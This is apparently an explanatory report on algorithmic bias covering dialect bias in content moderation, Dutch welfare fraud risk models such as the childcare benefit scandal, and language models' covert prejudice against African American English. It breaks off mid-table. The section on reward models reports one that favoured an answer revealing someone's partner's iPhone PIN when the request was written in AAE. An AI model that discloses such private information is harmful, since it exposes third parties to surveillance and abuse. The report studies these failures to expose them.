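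The 2019 classifiers are long out of date. A company can now give a large language model its written rules and ask whether a post breaks them, without collecting thousands of labelled examples for each rule. This removes one source of rater bias, but the model still learned what words mean from text in which some dialects are rare, and its makers usually tune it with people's ratings. The model's own judgements can also be biased against a dialect.

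For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann and colleagues sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including OpenAI's and Amazon's. The services often treated the name of a group, such as "black", as a sign of hate speech. They wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs and replies that argued against hate, but missed hatred expressed in coded language. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others.

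*Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2024) tested three large language models on 60 language varieties. The researchers produced versions of the same content in different dialects, partly with software and partly with human help, and found that the models' toxicity judgements could change with the dialect. Because the content was the same, these changes cannot be explained by one group's posts being more toxic, although software-made dialect may differ from what people write. Models have improved a great deal since both studies, so the results do not give error rates for late 2026. However, anyone can repeat the dialect test on a new model without access to a platform's private data.

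### Arabic and Hebrew on Meta's platforms

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into fighting between Israel and Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza. Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were removing or hiding their posts. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, called for an independent examination of whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias. Meta hired the consultancy BSR (2022), which published *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021*.

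At the time, Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none for Hebrew. It had also lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the crisis. BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more posts in Arabic than in Hebrew, even after adjusting for the number of speakers, and missed more violations in Hebrew.

When a company has a classifier for only one language, it can wrongly remove more posts in that language and miss more abuse in others. Suppose 10,000 posts in each of two languages include 100 that break the rules. In the first language, a classifier finds 80 of these and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900. In the second, the company relies on users, who report 30 of the violations and 10 harmless posts. If reviewers remove everything they receive, speakers of the first language lose 198 harmless posts and speakers of the second lose 10, while 20 abusive posts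 stay up in the first language and 70 in the second. The people threatened or insulted in those 70 posts may well speak the first language.

Meta also wrongly removed posts and restricted accounts on the Israeli side, and missed Arabic posts that incited violence against Israelis. BSR found hate speech and incitement against Palestinians, Arab Israelis and Jews, including Jewish communities outside the region.

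#### Posts sent to the wrong reviewers

Spoken Arabic varies greatly from country to country, but Meta may not have sent posts to reviewers who understood the author's dialect. BSR thought Meta's Arabic classifiers were probably also less accurate for Palestinian Arabic. The dialect is less common than some others, and the training labels probably repeated the mistakes of reviewers who did not know it. Hebrew reviewers were more likely to understand both the language and the events, since most Hebrew speakers live in Israel. Meta also had too few reviewers in either language when cases rose to as much as ten times their usual number.

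Meta hid #AlAqsa from search while people were using it to post about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites, which Israeli police had entered days earlier. A contractor had added the hashtag to a blocked list after copying terms from a US Treasury list that named the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, so the mistake involved neither a classifier nor a dialect.

A wrongful removal could also have lasting effects, because Meta gave users "strikes" for violations, which could make their accounts or posts harder to find. Strikes for praising a banned organisation were especially severe, and a mistaken strike remained unless the user appealed. Palestinians were more exposed to these strikes because Meta banned praise of Hamas even for its work as a government. A reviewer who understood the dialect would still have had to remove such a post.

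BSR concluded that Meta's policies and practices had affected Palestinians and Arabic speakers differently, though Meta had not intended to discriminate. BSR published no error rates because Meta's data were not good enough for formal disclosure. Nobody knew what share of posts in each language broke the rules, so the higher number of wrongful removals per Arabic-speaking user does not prove that a harmless Arabic post was more likely to be removed. BSR treated the poor matching of posts to reviewers as a possible cause for Meta to investigate.

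#### What Meta changed

In its first response, Meta (2022) said it had launched a Hebrew classifier and now required its own experts to approve additions to the lists of blocked terms. It agreed to carry out 10 of BSR's 21 recommendations and parts of another four.

A year later, Meta (2023) reported that it had reviewed two years of data and found that sending Arabic posts to reviewers by dialect would make decisions on the most serious content more precise. Meta did not publish the figures, but this is stronger evidence for BSR's suspicion than anything in the original review. Meta decided to add software that recognises dialects and described the new system as "a fundamental change".

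Meta had marked the recommendation on Hebrew classifiers as complete by September 2023. The following month, Hamas attacked Israel and the war in Gaza began. According to the Middle East Institute, Meta soon admitted internally that it had not been using the classifier on Instagram comments because there was not enough data. The Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh had welcomed the classifier but asked Meta to publish figures on how accurately it detected hate speech.

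By its next update, Meta (2024) had added moderation resources for Hebrew and improved its routing of Arabic posts during the war, but its work on dialects was still in progress. It had also replaced its ban on "praise" of dangerous organisations with a narrower ban on "glorification", and allowed more political discussion of them. The internal documents that the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre describes contained no measure of how precisely Meta enforced its rules in Hebrew. Meta said it had several ways of checking Hebrew moderation, including audits by Hebrew speakers.

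### Languages with little training data

Researchers call a language "low-resource" if it lacks enough good digital text to train software, however many people speak it. In *Content Moderation in the Global South*, Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025) compared four such languages or dialect groups for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights organisation. Maghrebi Arabic, the Arabic of north-west Africa, has about 100 million speakers. Kiswahili and Tamil have about 80 million each, and Quechua, a family of Indigenous languages in the Andes, has about 10 million.

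Researchers surveyed 562 frequent social media users and interviewed moderators, company staff and language researchers. Among Tamil users, 58% said that a platform had removed or restricted their posts, compared with 42% of Quechua users, 41% of Maghrebi Arabic users and 22% of Kiswahili users. Some of the removals were surely justified and the people surveyed were not a random sample, so these figures are not error rates. The interviews are more useful because they show how the mistakes happen.

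Moderators told Elswah that companies assigned them posts from anywhere in the Arab world. The word *qar'a* means a bottle of water in Algeria and a pumpkin in Tunisia, and misunderstandings are more serious when the word might be a threat or a slur. One TikTok moderator reviewed about 170 videos a day and had 20 seconds to a minute for each, which left little time to look up an unfamiliar phrase. Kiswahili moderation showed the same pattern. Contractors hired mostly Kenyans, partly to avoid visas, although Tanzania has more Kiswahili speakers.

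The classifiers had similar gaps. Maghrebi users often write Arabic in Latin letters and numbers, or mix it with French in one sentence, but the training data contain few examples of either, and some of the raters who labelled the data did not speak the dialects. Content creators reported that Instagram instantly hid comments containing "Allah Akbar" ("God is the greatest"), a phrase people use in prayer and to express joy. A researcher at a social media company suggested that nobody involved in training the model had known enough to prevent this. Elswah did not test the claim, but a model is likely to make this kind of error if most of its training examples of the phrase come from posts about terrorism.

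Much of the Tamil training text comes from government documents and classical literature, while people online write a spoken form of Tamil, often in Latin letters and mixed with English. Some moderators in the region saw only an English machine translation of the post and were not told the original language. They could not have recognised when the translation had made a Tamil insult harmless or turned a joke into an insult.

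Quechua speakers described the clearest cases of missed abuse. Former moderators said that a company's rules had been translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua, so they had no rule for removing a Quechua insult that had no Spanish equivalent. One company representative said that the company machine-translated some Quechua posts into Spanish for review, which surprised language researchers who thought the technology was not ready. Some users had noticed the lack of moderation and switched to Quechua to post things that a platform would have removed in Spanish. The lack of moderation also protected people who harassed Quechua speakers. Thakur, in *Our Content Should Be Treated Differently* (2026), reports that women who post in Quechua face abuse for their race, gender and language, and that companies' AI tools work worse in Quechua.

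More data would help, but scarce data is only part of the problem, according to interviews with 22 AI experts working on the same four languages in *Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025). Local researchers have already built datasets and lists of slurs, but Elswah and colleagues found that few companies used them. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, assigns moderators to posts from their own country and relies mainly on people rather than software. Its users were largely satisfied, but it has only about three million, and a global company would need far more reviewers to do the same.

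### Whether disagreement between raters is noise

Taking a majority vote makes sense when raters disagree because of random mistakes. If each rater independently gives the wrong label 20% of the time, the majority of five raters will be right 94% of the time. Now suppose that the raters make no such mistakes, but only 20% of them speak the dialect. Those who speak it recognise a post as friendly, and the rest think it is offensive. The majority of five will be wrong 94% of the time, and hiring more raters from the same pool will make the majority wrong more often.

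Standard measures of agreement cannot distinguish these situations. In Sap and colleagues' experiment, pairs of raters agreed 76% of the time on whether a tweet could offend anyone and 74% of the time on whether it offended them personally. Researchers often correct such figures for lucky agreement with a measure called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

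Kappa was 0.48 for the question about anyone and 0.30 for the personal question, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 54% and 63%, respectively. The raters agreed only moderately, and the reason cannot be determined from kappa. Developers could ask the same people again later, since careless answers are more likely to change than considered ones. They could also check whether speakers of the dialect agree with one another but disagree with everyone else.

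Some disagreement between raters reflects their beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap and colleagues found that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Averaging their labels with everyone else's would push a classifier towards flagging harmless posts in AAE and missing anti-Black abuse.

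It also matters whether raters are asked to apply a platform's rules or to give their own opinion. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), by Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen, collected 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted and had ten Arab raters judge each one both ways. The raters' understanding of the rules differed clearly from how Facebook had applied them. If raters disagree about a written rule, the company may need to clarify it, but clearer wording won't settle a disagreement about what is offensive. The study covered only deleted posts, so it could not measure how much abuse Facebook had missed.

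Developers can keep every rater's label instead of taking a majority vote. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, trained one model to predict each rater's answer separately. On seven classification tasks, it did as well as or better than models trained on majority labels. It could also indicate which posts raters were likely to disagree on, and a company could send those to a reviewer who knows the dialect.

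In *Jury Learning* (Gordon and colleagues, 2022), the person running the system chooses whose opinions count. The model predicts individual raters' answers, then assembles an imaginary jury with the chosen mix of people and uses its verdict. When asked to choose juries, moderators and other practitioners created more diverse ones, which changed 14% of the decisions.

These methods require developers to record who the raters are, which raises privacy concerns, and to recruit enough of them from each group. A model cannot predict the views of Quechua speakers if none of them labelled anything. Someone must also decide who belongs on the jury, which matters because a community's majority can be intolerant of its minorities. TikTok already adapts some rules to local norms, and Elswah and colleagues warn that this can suppress posts about women's rights or LGBTQ+ people in places where those norms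 are hostile to them. A jury of local raters could do the same unless it included people whose posts the majority wanted removed.

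## Welfare fraud scoring in the Netherlands

A model that predicts welfare fraud learns from past investigations, which cover only some claimants. If officials have checked one group more than another, the model's examples will contain more of that group's mistakes. Dutch authorities have built several such models. The best known scored childcare benefit applications for the national tax authority. Journalists later obtained and tested two others, from the cities of Rotterdam and Amsterdam.

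### Nationality in the childcare benefit model

Parents in the Netherlands who work or study can claim a benefit that covers part of their childcare costs. The tax authority's benefits office pays it in advance and works out the exact entitlement later. From April 2013 to November 2019, the office ran a risk model every month, just before the payments went out, to choose which new or changed applications its staff should check by hand. A second version of the model covered rent benefit.

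The finance ministry's 2021 letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, describes how the model worked. Staff gave it thousands of examples of correct and incorrect applications, and it weighted each indicator by how well that indicator distinguished the two. The indicators included income, benefit debts, the number of children, whether the parent had a partner, and the distance between home and nursery. Each application got a score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% scored below 0.2. Staff checked the highest-scoring applications without knowing the score or the reasons for it.

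One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials included it partly because of a recent fraud in which a gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names. Staff also believed that foreign applicants found the forms difficult and made more mistakes. Not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score, though never enough by itself to trigger a check. The office dropped the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 because it no longer helped predict errors.

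The model also used the age of the applicant's citizen service number, which Dutch residents get at birth or after moving to the country. According to the office's documentation, this was meant to show how long someone had been in the Netherlands. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) acknowledges that this indicator can be linked to nationality, so deleting the nationality question would have left a proxy in place. The ministry compared the roughly 79,000 people whom staff checked between 2014 and 2019 with everyone receiving the benefits. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among those checked.

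#### Discrimination by nationality or by race

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated after a tip-off in April 2017. That July, the tax authority told it that nationality played no part in selecting parents for extra checks. In April 2019, the director of the benefits office admitted that the tax authority's answers had been wrong or incomplete. The data protection authority's 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, concluded that the indicator discriminated by nationality without an objective justification. Foreigners who live in the country legally can be entitled to the benefit, so a question about Dutch nationality could not establish who qualified. The office could have asked about legal residence instead.

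Officials had also used nationality outside the model. From July 2013 they counted applications by nationality every month. In January 2014 they pulled the records of every Ghanaian applicant since the start of 2013, although their own analysis had found no link between nationality and misuse. A month later they did the same for Bulgarian applicants. The authority judged this discriminatory too, and in 2021 it fined the finance minister.

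It did not find racial discrimination, because it could not establish that the office had meant to distinguish people by race or ethnic origin, or could have foreseen doing so. But Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls the model racial profiling, because it treated foreign nationality as a sign of likely wrongdoing. The model counted dual nationals as Dutch, which supports the narrower finding, since a parent with Dutch and Moroccan passports scored the same on this indicator as one with only a Dutch passport. However, people without Dutch nationality are more likely to belong to an ethnic minority, and the citizen number could raise the score of an immigrant who had since become Dutch. Selection rates by ethnic origin would show how large the effect was.

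### Harsh law and the conduct of officials

A check could ruin a family because the office could reclaim the entire childcare benefit if the parents had underpaid their own share of the costs or a signature was missing from the contract. Parents on low incomes could get up to 96% of their costs back and had to pay the rest themselves. The poorest families received the most, so they also owed the most when the benefit was reclaimed. For example, if childcare cost €12,000 a year, a family reimbursed at 96% received €11,520 and had to pay €480. If it paid only €400, it could have to repay the full €11,520 over a shortfall of €80.

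According to Amnesty International, if parents the office had labelled as fraudsters owed more than €3,000, it automatically classed them as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from paying in instalments. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. Some lost their homes or jobs, and some marriages broke up. The office also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to reclaim as much as it could.

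In *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), a committee of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, traced these practices to all three branches of government. When parliament designed the system in 2004 and 2005, the Council of State, which advises on legislation, recommended a clause allowing exceptions in cases of hardship. The government refused because it wanted the office to run like a machine. Investigators treated whole groups of parents as suspects even though they knew some had acted in good faith. The administrative courts accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

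The committee's remit did not include risk profiles based on nationality, but a later inquiry covered the use of data. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*, a summary of the inquiry's 2024 report, says that the state violated people's rights to privacy and equal treatment when it used data to combat fraud. It also blames members of parliament for promoting tough policies.

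### How much of the harm came from the model

Popular accounts of the scandal often blame the software too much. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, by Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that investigates such systems, says an algorithm played "a leading role". The benefits office's own figures suggest a smaller role. They come from *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, a 2024 study of what happened to people after the model selected them.

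The model selected almost 93,000 applications from just over 80,000 people. About 5,500 of those people, or 7%, are parents the government has recognised as victims of the scandal. By mid-2021, 42,000 parents had come forward, so most victims probably came to the office's attention in some other way. But the 7% figure understates the risk for parents, because about 67,000 of the selected applications were for rent benefit. If all 5,500 victims were among the 26,000 childcare applications, the share would be about a fifth.

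Staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of the selected cases. This rate reflects the rules as much as the model's ability to find errors. The finance ministry admits that the office wrongly cut benefits when parents failed to send documents, or when its own staff failed to record them properly. The model could then be trained on these decisions as examples of incorrect applications, which would further raise the risk scores of people who struggled with official letters in Dutch.

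The 2024 study also examined whether staff treated people more harshly when the model had picked them. It compared 1,200 of those cases with 1,200 that the office had selected by other means, and found no sign of harsher treatment. Among childcare cases in which the parent sent no reply or an incomplete one, staff sent a reminder in 71 of 221 cases from the model and in 14 of 197 others. Most parents in both groups got no reminder before the office acted. The comparison is weaker because the office's own staff reviewed the files, though two outside professors checked the method, and because the comparison group for rent benefit turned out to be unsuitable.

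The model did harm by subjecting more foreign and poor applicants to checks, even if staff treated everyone alike after selection. It helped determine who was checked, but the possible consequences depended on the law and the officials. Staff also passed the scores to other teams, including some investigating organised fraud and terrorist financing. A review by the accountants PwC found that this sharing had not directly led to benefit cuts, but the 2024 study could not rule out other effects on people's private lives.

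### Rotterdam's 315 inputs

Rotterdam used a model from 2017 to 2021 to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to reinvestigate. Journalists obtained the model and published their tests in 2023. The model used 315 inputs, including age, sex, neighbourhood, relationships and caseworkers' impressions of a person. According to Lighthouse Reports, it ranked people partly on their clothing and their fluency in Dutch, and it targeted single mothers with migrant backgrounds.

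The city trained the model on 12,707 past investigations, so caseworkers' reasons for suspecting people helped determine who was in the data. Fluency in Dutch could also act as a proxy for ethnic origin.

The journalists had the model, so they could test the effect of each trait directly. They took a person's record, changed only one trait and calculated the score again. Being a woman, being a parent and speaking poor Dutch each raised the score. The two records were otherwise identical, so the usual excuse that two groups differ in other ways does not apply.

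The effect of one trait on the score depends on the rest of the record, because the model combined hundreds of decision trees, each a branching set of yes-or-no questions. Suppose one tree adds 0.02 for poor Dutch, and another adds 0.10 for poor Dutch combined with having a child. Changing only language skill to poor then raises a childless person's score by 0.02 and a parent's by 0.12. An average over everyone would understate the effect on parents. The test can also understate the total effect of being an immigrant, since a person with poor Dutch may differ from others in several inputs at once. It also cannot show whether a higher score is wrong, because the journalists would have needed reliable data on outcomes to determine that.

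Rotterdam told the journalists that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Other Dutch authorities also scored people without such a test. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes a spreadsheet that more than a hundred municipalities used over two decades. A high score often led to extra checks, including unannounced home visits. The journalists reconstructed the spreadsheet's calculations and called the results random and prejudiced. The national student finance agency scored students on their type of education, their age and how far they lived from their parents, which made students with a migrant background more likely to face a fraud check. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) calls that system discriminatory.

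### How checks create the difference they seem to find

Training a model on past findings can make two equally honest groups look different. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and 5% of each group have an irregularity in their claim. Officials check 300 people chosen at random from group A and 100 chosen at random from group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with an irregularity | 50 | 50 |
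| People checked | 300 | 100 |
| Irregularities found | 15 | 5 |
| Findings per resident | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Findings per check | 5% | 5% |

A model that learns from findings per resident will rate group A as three times as risky. If the office then divides its next 400 checks in proportion to that risk, it will again make 300 in A and 100 in B and find 15 and 5, so the false difference will never correct itself. If the office instead checks the riskiest people first, all 400 checks will go to group A, producing 20 findings there and none in B, which seems to confirm the model. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes the same loop in policing.

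Developers can correct for this by counting findings per check. They can train only on people whom officials checked, or weight each checked person by one divided by their chance of being checked. With these weights, each finding in A counts 3.33 times and each finding in B counts 10 times, which gives 50 irregularities in each group. To do this, the office must record every check, including those that found nothing, and how it chose each person. Many offices keep good records only of cases where they found something.

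Even complete records are not enough if officials chose whom to check for reasons they did not write down. Suppose they checked group A at random but checked people in group B only after good tip-offs, and found irregularities in 15 of the 100 people they checked in B. Judged by findings per check, B would look three times as risky as A, although the true rate is still 5% in both groups. The most reliable remedy is to check a random sample of claims from both groups, but this is expensive when irregularities are rare. To estimate a 5% rate to within one percentage point, an office needs about 1,800 random checks in each group, and about 1,700 of those people will have done nothing wrong.

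The childcare benefit model had a partial safeguard against this loop. The office retrained it on cases the model had selected, but included both correct and incorrect applications and added some randomly chosen cases. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, the nationality indicator lost influence as the model was trained on more correct applications from foreigners. By then, however, the indicator had been in use for more than five years, and retraining could not fix cases where staff had wrongly recorded an application as incorrect.

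### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam began with more safeguards than Rotterdam. Its Smart Check model was meant to pick out new welfare applications that merited investigation. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of justified ones, and no bias against vulnerable groups. The city's public entry for the model in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists a privacy assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethics guide. The city also consulted its Participation Council, which represents people on welfare and opposed the plan.

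When journalists requested the code and documents in January 2023, Amsterdam complied at once. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* presents the findings of Lighthouse Reports and its partners, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists designed tests, and the city ran them and returned the totals. This allowed outsiders to audit a welfare model without seeing anyone's file, but they had to trust the city's totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

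The model used 15 features, none of which was sex, nationality or ethnic background. It flagged applications that scored above 0.56. An investigator could then ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. The city had trained the model on past investigations and admitted that the labels depended on subjective judgement.

#### Choosing a measure of fairness

The results for the first version show why the choice of measure mattered. The table converts the published percentages into numbers per 1,000 applicants.

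| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, per 1,000 applicants | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged, per 1,000 applicants | 137 | 177 |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags as a share of people who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The third row suggests bias against Dutch applicants, because flags on them were more often wrong, while the other rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants. As with the American risk scores, the measures conflict because the recorded base rates differ. The figures imply that officials judged 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants to merit investigation.

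The city chose the measure in the second row, the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That aim is sensible, but the measure made the gap look smaller. The share wrongly flagged was about 30% higher for non-Dutch applicants, while the false positive rate in the last row was 70% higher for them.

The city tested this version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Officials reinvestigated the flagged cases without any consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. The caseworkers' own selections had different biases. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and non-Dutch applicants apparently less often than Dutch ones.

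#### Reweighting the training data

The city then changed the weight of each past case in training, giving more to Western applicants who had merited investigation and non-Western applicants who had not, and less to everyone else. A common formula for such weights makes the label, whether an applicant merited investigation, independent of the group. Suppose that in the old records 40% of 600 Western applicants and 60% of 400 non-Western applicants merited investigation, or 48% overall.

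| Past cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, merited investigation | 240 | 1.20 | 288 |
| Western, did not | 360 | 0.87 | 312 |
| Non-Western, merited investigation | 240 | 0.80 | 192 |
| Non-Western, did not | 160 | 1.30 | 208 |

In the weighted data, 48% of each group merited investigation, so features that reveal who is non-Western are less useful for prediction. The method needs each applicant's nationality during training but not to score new people. Weighting makes sense if the original difference came from prejudiced labels or uneven checks. If the difference was real, weighting makes the model less accurate to distribute its errors differently.

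In Amsterdam, reweighting removed most of the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants. However, the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the disadvantage for full-time parents, whom the city had not tried to protect. A more accurate model can improve on several measures together, so Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the case when it calls such trade-offs mathematically unavoidable. But reweighting alone adds no new information that would make such an improvement possible.

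#### The pilot

From June to August 2023 the city used the reweighted model on real applications, this time carrying out real investigations. The bias reversed. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations than the old process but was barely better at finding applications that merited one. The city announced in late November 2023 that it would shelve the project.

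The makeup of the training data probably explains part of this failure. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in practice. If nothing else differed, a score of 0.56 from a model trained on evenly split cases would mean only about a 9% chance that a person merits investigation, in a population where 7% do. A higher threshold could have reduced needless investigations.

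The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Applicants in the summer of 2023 may have differed from earlier ones, and chance could more easily have affected just three months of results. The city also could not tell whether caseworkers would have done better on the same applications, because it had replaced them with the model instead of running both in parallel.

### Two readings of Amsterdam

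Amsterdam's experience can be read as proof that testing works. Officials measured errors by group, first on cases where a mistake harmed nobody, and found a bias that no one had programmed. They tested the model again after trying to correct the bias, and ended the project when the model failed. Rotterdam never looked for bias, and the childcare model ran for more than six years. On this view, cities should test for longer, compare the model with a human comparison group, and set the threshold and labels before a live trial.

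The case can also be read as proof that cities should not score welfare applicants at all. The Pulitzer Center, which carries MIT Technology Review's story, reports that officials followed emerging best practice and spent a vast amount of time and money. The system was still neither fair nor effective, and some people faced needless investigations during the pilot. A city could have spent the same money helping people fill in the forms. The benefits office thinks that clearer instructions, some in other languages, may have reduced errors among foreign applicants.

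One city's failed model does not prove that all such models will fail, especially since its labels were subjective and its threshold was probably too low. The tests succeeded, but they do not support using the model, because they found no benefit that could offset its risks. An office that wants to try again should first have to show, on a random sample of claims, that scoring finds more errors than its staff do, with fewer needless investigations. Neither Dutch city had shown this before using its model on real people.

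### Compensation and Dutch rules

The government set compensation for recognised victims of the childcare scandal at €30,000, or more if their losses were higher. By June 2021 it had paid 19,000 parents. Amnesty International objected that the scheme offered nothing for discrimination by the model, and called for separate compensation and a ban on using nationality, ethnicity or proxies for them to predict crime or fraud. In its December 2024 study, the benefits office still left open whether to compensate people selected by the model. The study found that staff treated these people no more harshly than others, which weakens a claim based on what happened during the check but not one based on discriminatory selection.

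Investigators were also still finding problems with older systems. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Onderzoek naar RAM en de ‘met RAM vergelijkbare systemen’* (2025) concerns another of the tax authority's risk models. After a review by the accountants KPMG, the finance ministry had concluded that using the model broke privacy and security rules.

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, will require public registration of systems it classes as high-risk. Registration would have made the childcare model harder to hide, but it does not determine which measure of fairness an office should use or how much error it should accept. In May 2026, a commission in the Netherlands went further, warning that data-driven fraud profiling risks discrimination and urging a halt to it, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*.

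## Language models and speakers of African American English

Rotterdam's fraud model could count welfare recipients' poor Dutch against them because the city had recorded their language skills. No such record is necessary with a language model, which processes what people write directly. Chatbots run on these models, and employers have begun using them to assess job applicants. In tests, several models associated African American English (AAE) with laziness, low-status jobs and guilt, although they gave very positive descriptions when researchers asked explicitly about Black people.

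### How a model learns associations from text

Developers first train a language model on a huge collection of text, mostly web pages. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word in a passage, and training adjusts its internal numbers to make the word that came next more probable. If a dialect often appears near words like "lazy" on those pages, the model will give "lazy" a higher probability after text in that dialect, even if nobody labels the text or writes a rule.

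What a model learns about AAE speakers therefore depends on who wrote its training text. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 openly available training collections and found AAE in as little as 0.007% of documents. Even that figure is probably too high, because three AAE speakers who checked a sample from C4, a widely used collection of web pages, found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the texts the search software had picked out.

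The AAE speakers thought 51% of the texts with such features probably did not come from a native speaker. Most of these did not look human-written. Others came from companies imitating the dialect in advertising, or from forum users exaggerating it. At least 12% of the documents the software picked out overlapped with hip hop lyrics, which are a poor guide to how people speak at work or in court.

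Developers also clean their training text with automatic filters, and 13 of the 16 filters that Deas and colleagues tested were more likely to remove AAE than the English typical of white Americans. Some of these filters screen for toxic language, and human raters doing the same task have often mistaken AAE for abuse. The researchers did not train models on different mixtures of text, so they did not establish how much of a model's prejudice comes from these gaps in its training text.

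#### Training on human preferences

After this first stage a model can continue any kind of text, including racist text, so companies train it further on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people picked, and tune the language model to produce high-scoring answers.

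Raters usually reject answers that insult Black people, so training on their ratings changes what the model openly says about Black people. It is less likely to change how the model responds to a dialect, because raters compare two answers to a single prompt. To notice a difference, they would need to see how the model answers the same prompt written in two dialects.

Reward models can also be less reliable in AAE. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 of them on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, then used software to translate the prompts and answers into AAE and repeated the test. The reward models scored the better answer higher about 4 percentage points less often in AAE, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One reward model gave a refusal the higher score when a user asked for their partner's iPhone PIN in standard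 English, but gave the higher score to the answer that revealed the PIN when the question was in AAE.

The translation software may have caused part of the drop by producing unnatural sentences. Mire and colleagues also tested the reward models on 2,365 pairs of texts written or translated by people. Nine models gave higher average scores to the AAE versions, six gave them lower scores, and two showed no significant difference. But these texts were mostly tweets with no prompt, which reward models don't normally score.

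All 17 reward models favoured replies in standard English, even when the prompt was in AAE. Some users may want replies in standard English. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used their dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

### The matched guise method

Linguists have long studied attitudes to speech with the matched guise method. Listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and judge each speaker's character, without being told the experiment is about speech. If the recordings have the same content, any difference in the judgements must come from how the speakers talk.

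Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted the method to language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Nature, 2024). They used 2,019 tweets in AAE, each paired with a translation into standard American English. For example, they paired "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream cus they ..." with "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream because they ...". They gave the models these texts without mentioning race.

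They put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability that the model gave to possible next words. The score for a word x is the average, over all pairs, of

ln [ P(x | AAE text) / P(x | standard text) ]

Suppose a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.02 after the AAE version of a tweet and 0.01 after the standard version. The ratio is 2, and its natural logarithm is 0.69. A positive average across tweet pairs means the model associates the word more with AAE, and zero means the dialect makes no difference on average. Tests that swap the names on otherwise identical CVs use the same logic.

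The researchers also ran a second version with 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect, because people who speak differently may also write about different things. This version is closer to how an employer might compare two applicants' posts, but a difference in the results could come from the topic, so the paired tweets are better evidence about dialect.

### Jobs, verdicts and sentences

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 models from the GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families. When asked about jobs, the models associated AAE speakers least with occupations such as psychologist, professor and economist, and most with cook, soldier and guard. Across 65 occupations, the strength of a job's association with AAE accounted for about a fifth of the variation in prestige. The pattern was much weaker in GPT-3.5, which associated the dialect mainly with music and entertainment.

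For the legal experiments, the researchers described a defendant and gave the model a single tweet as the defendant's statement. In one experiment, the defendant was accused of an unspecified crime, and the researchers compared the probabilities of "convicted" and "acquitted". In the other, the defendant had committed first-degree murder, and the model chose between a life sentence and a death sentence. In a similar test, the model judged whether the speaker's IQ was high or low. An earlier version of the paper, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), gives separate figures for each model.

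| Outcome the model preferred | AAE | Standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction, all models tested | 68.7% | 62.1% |
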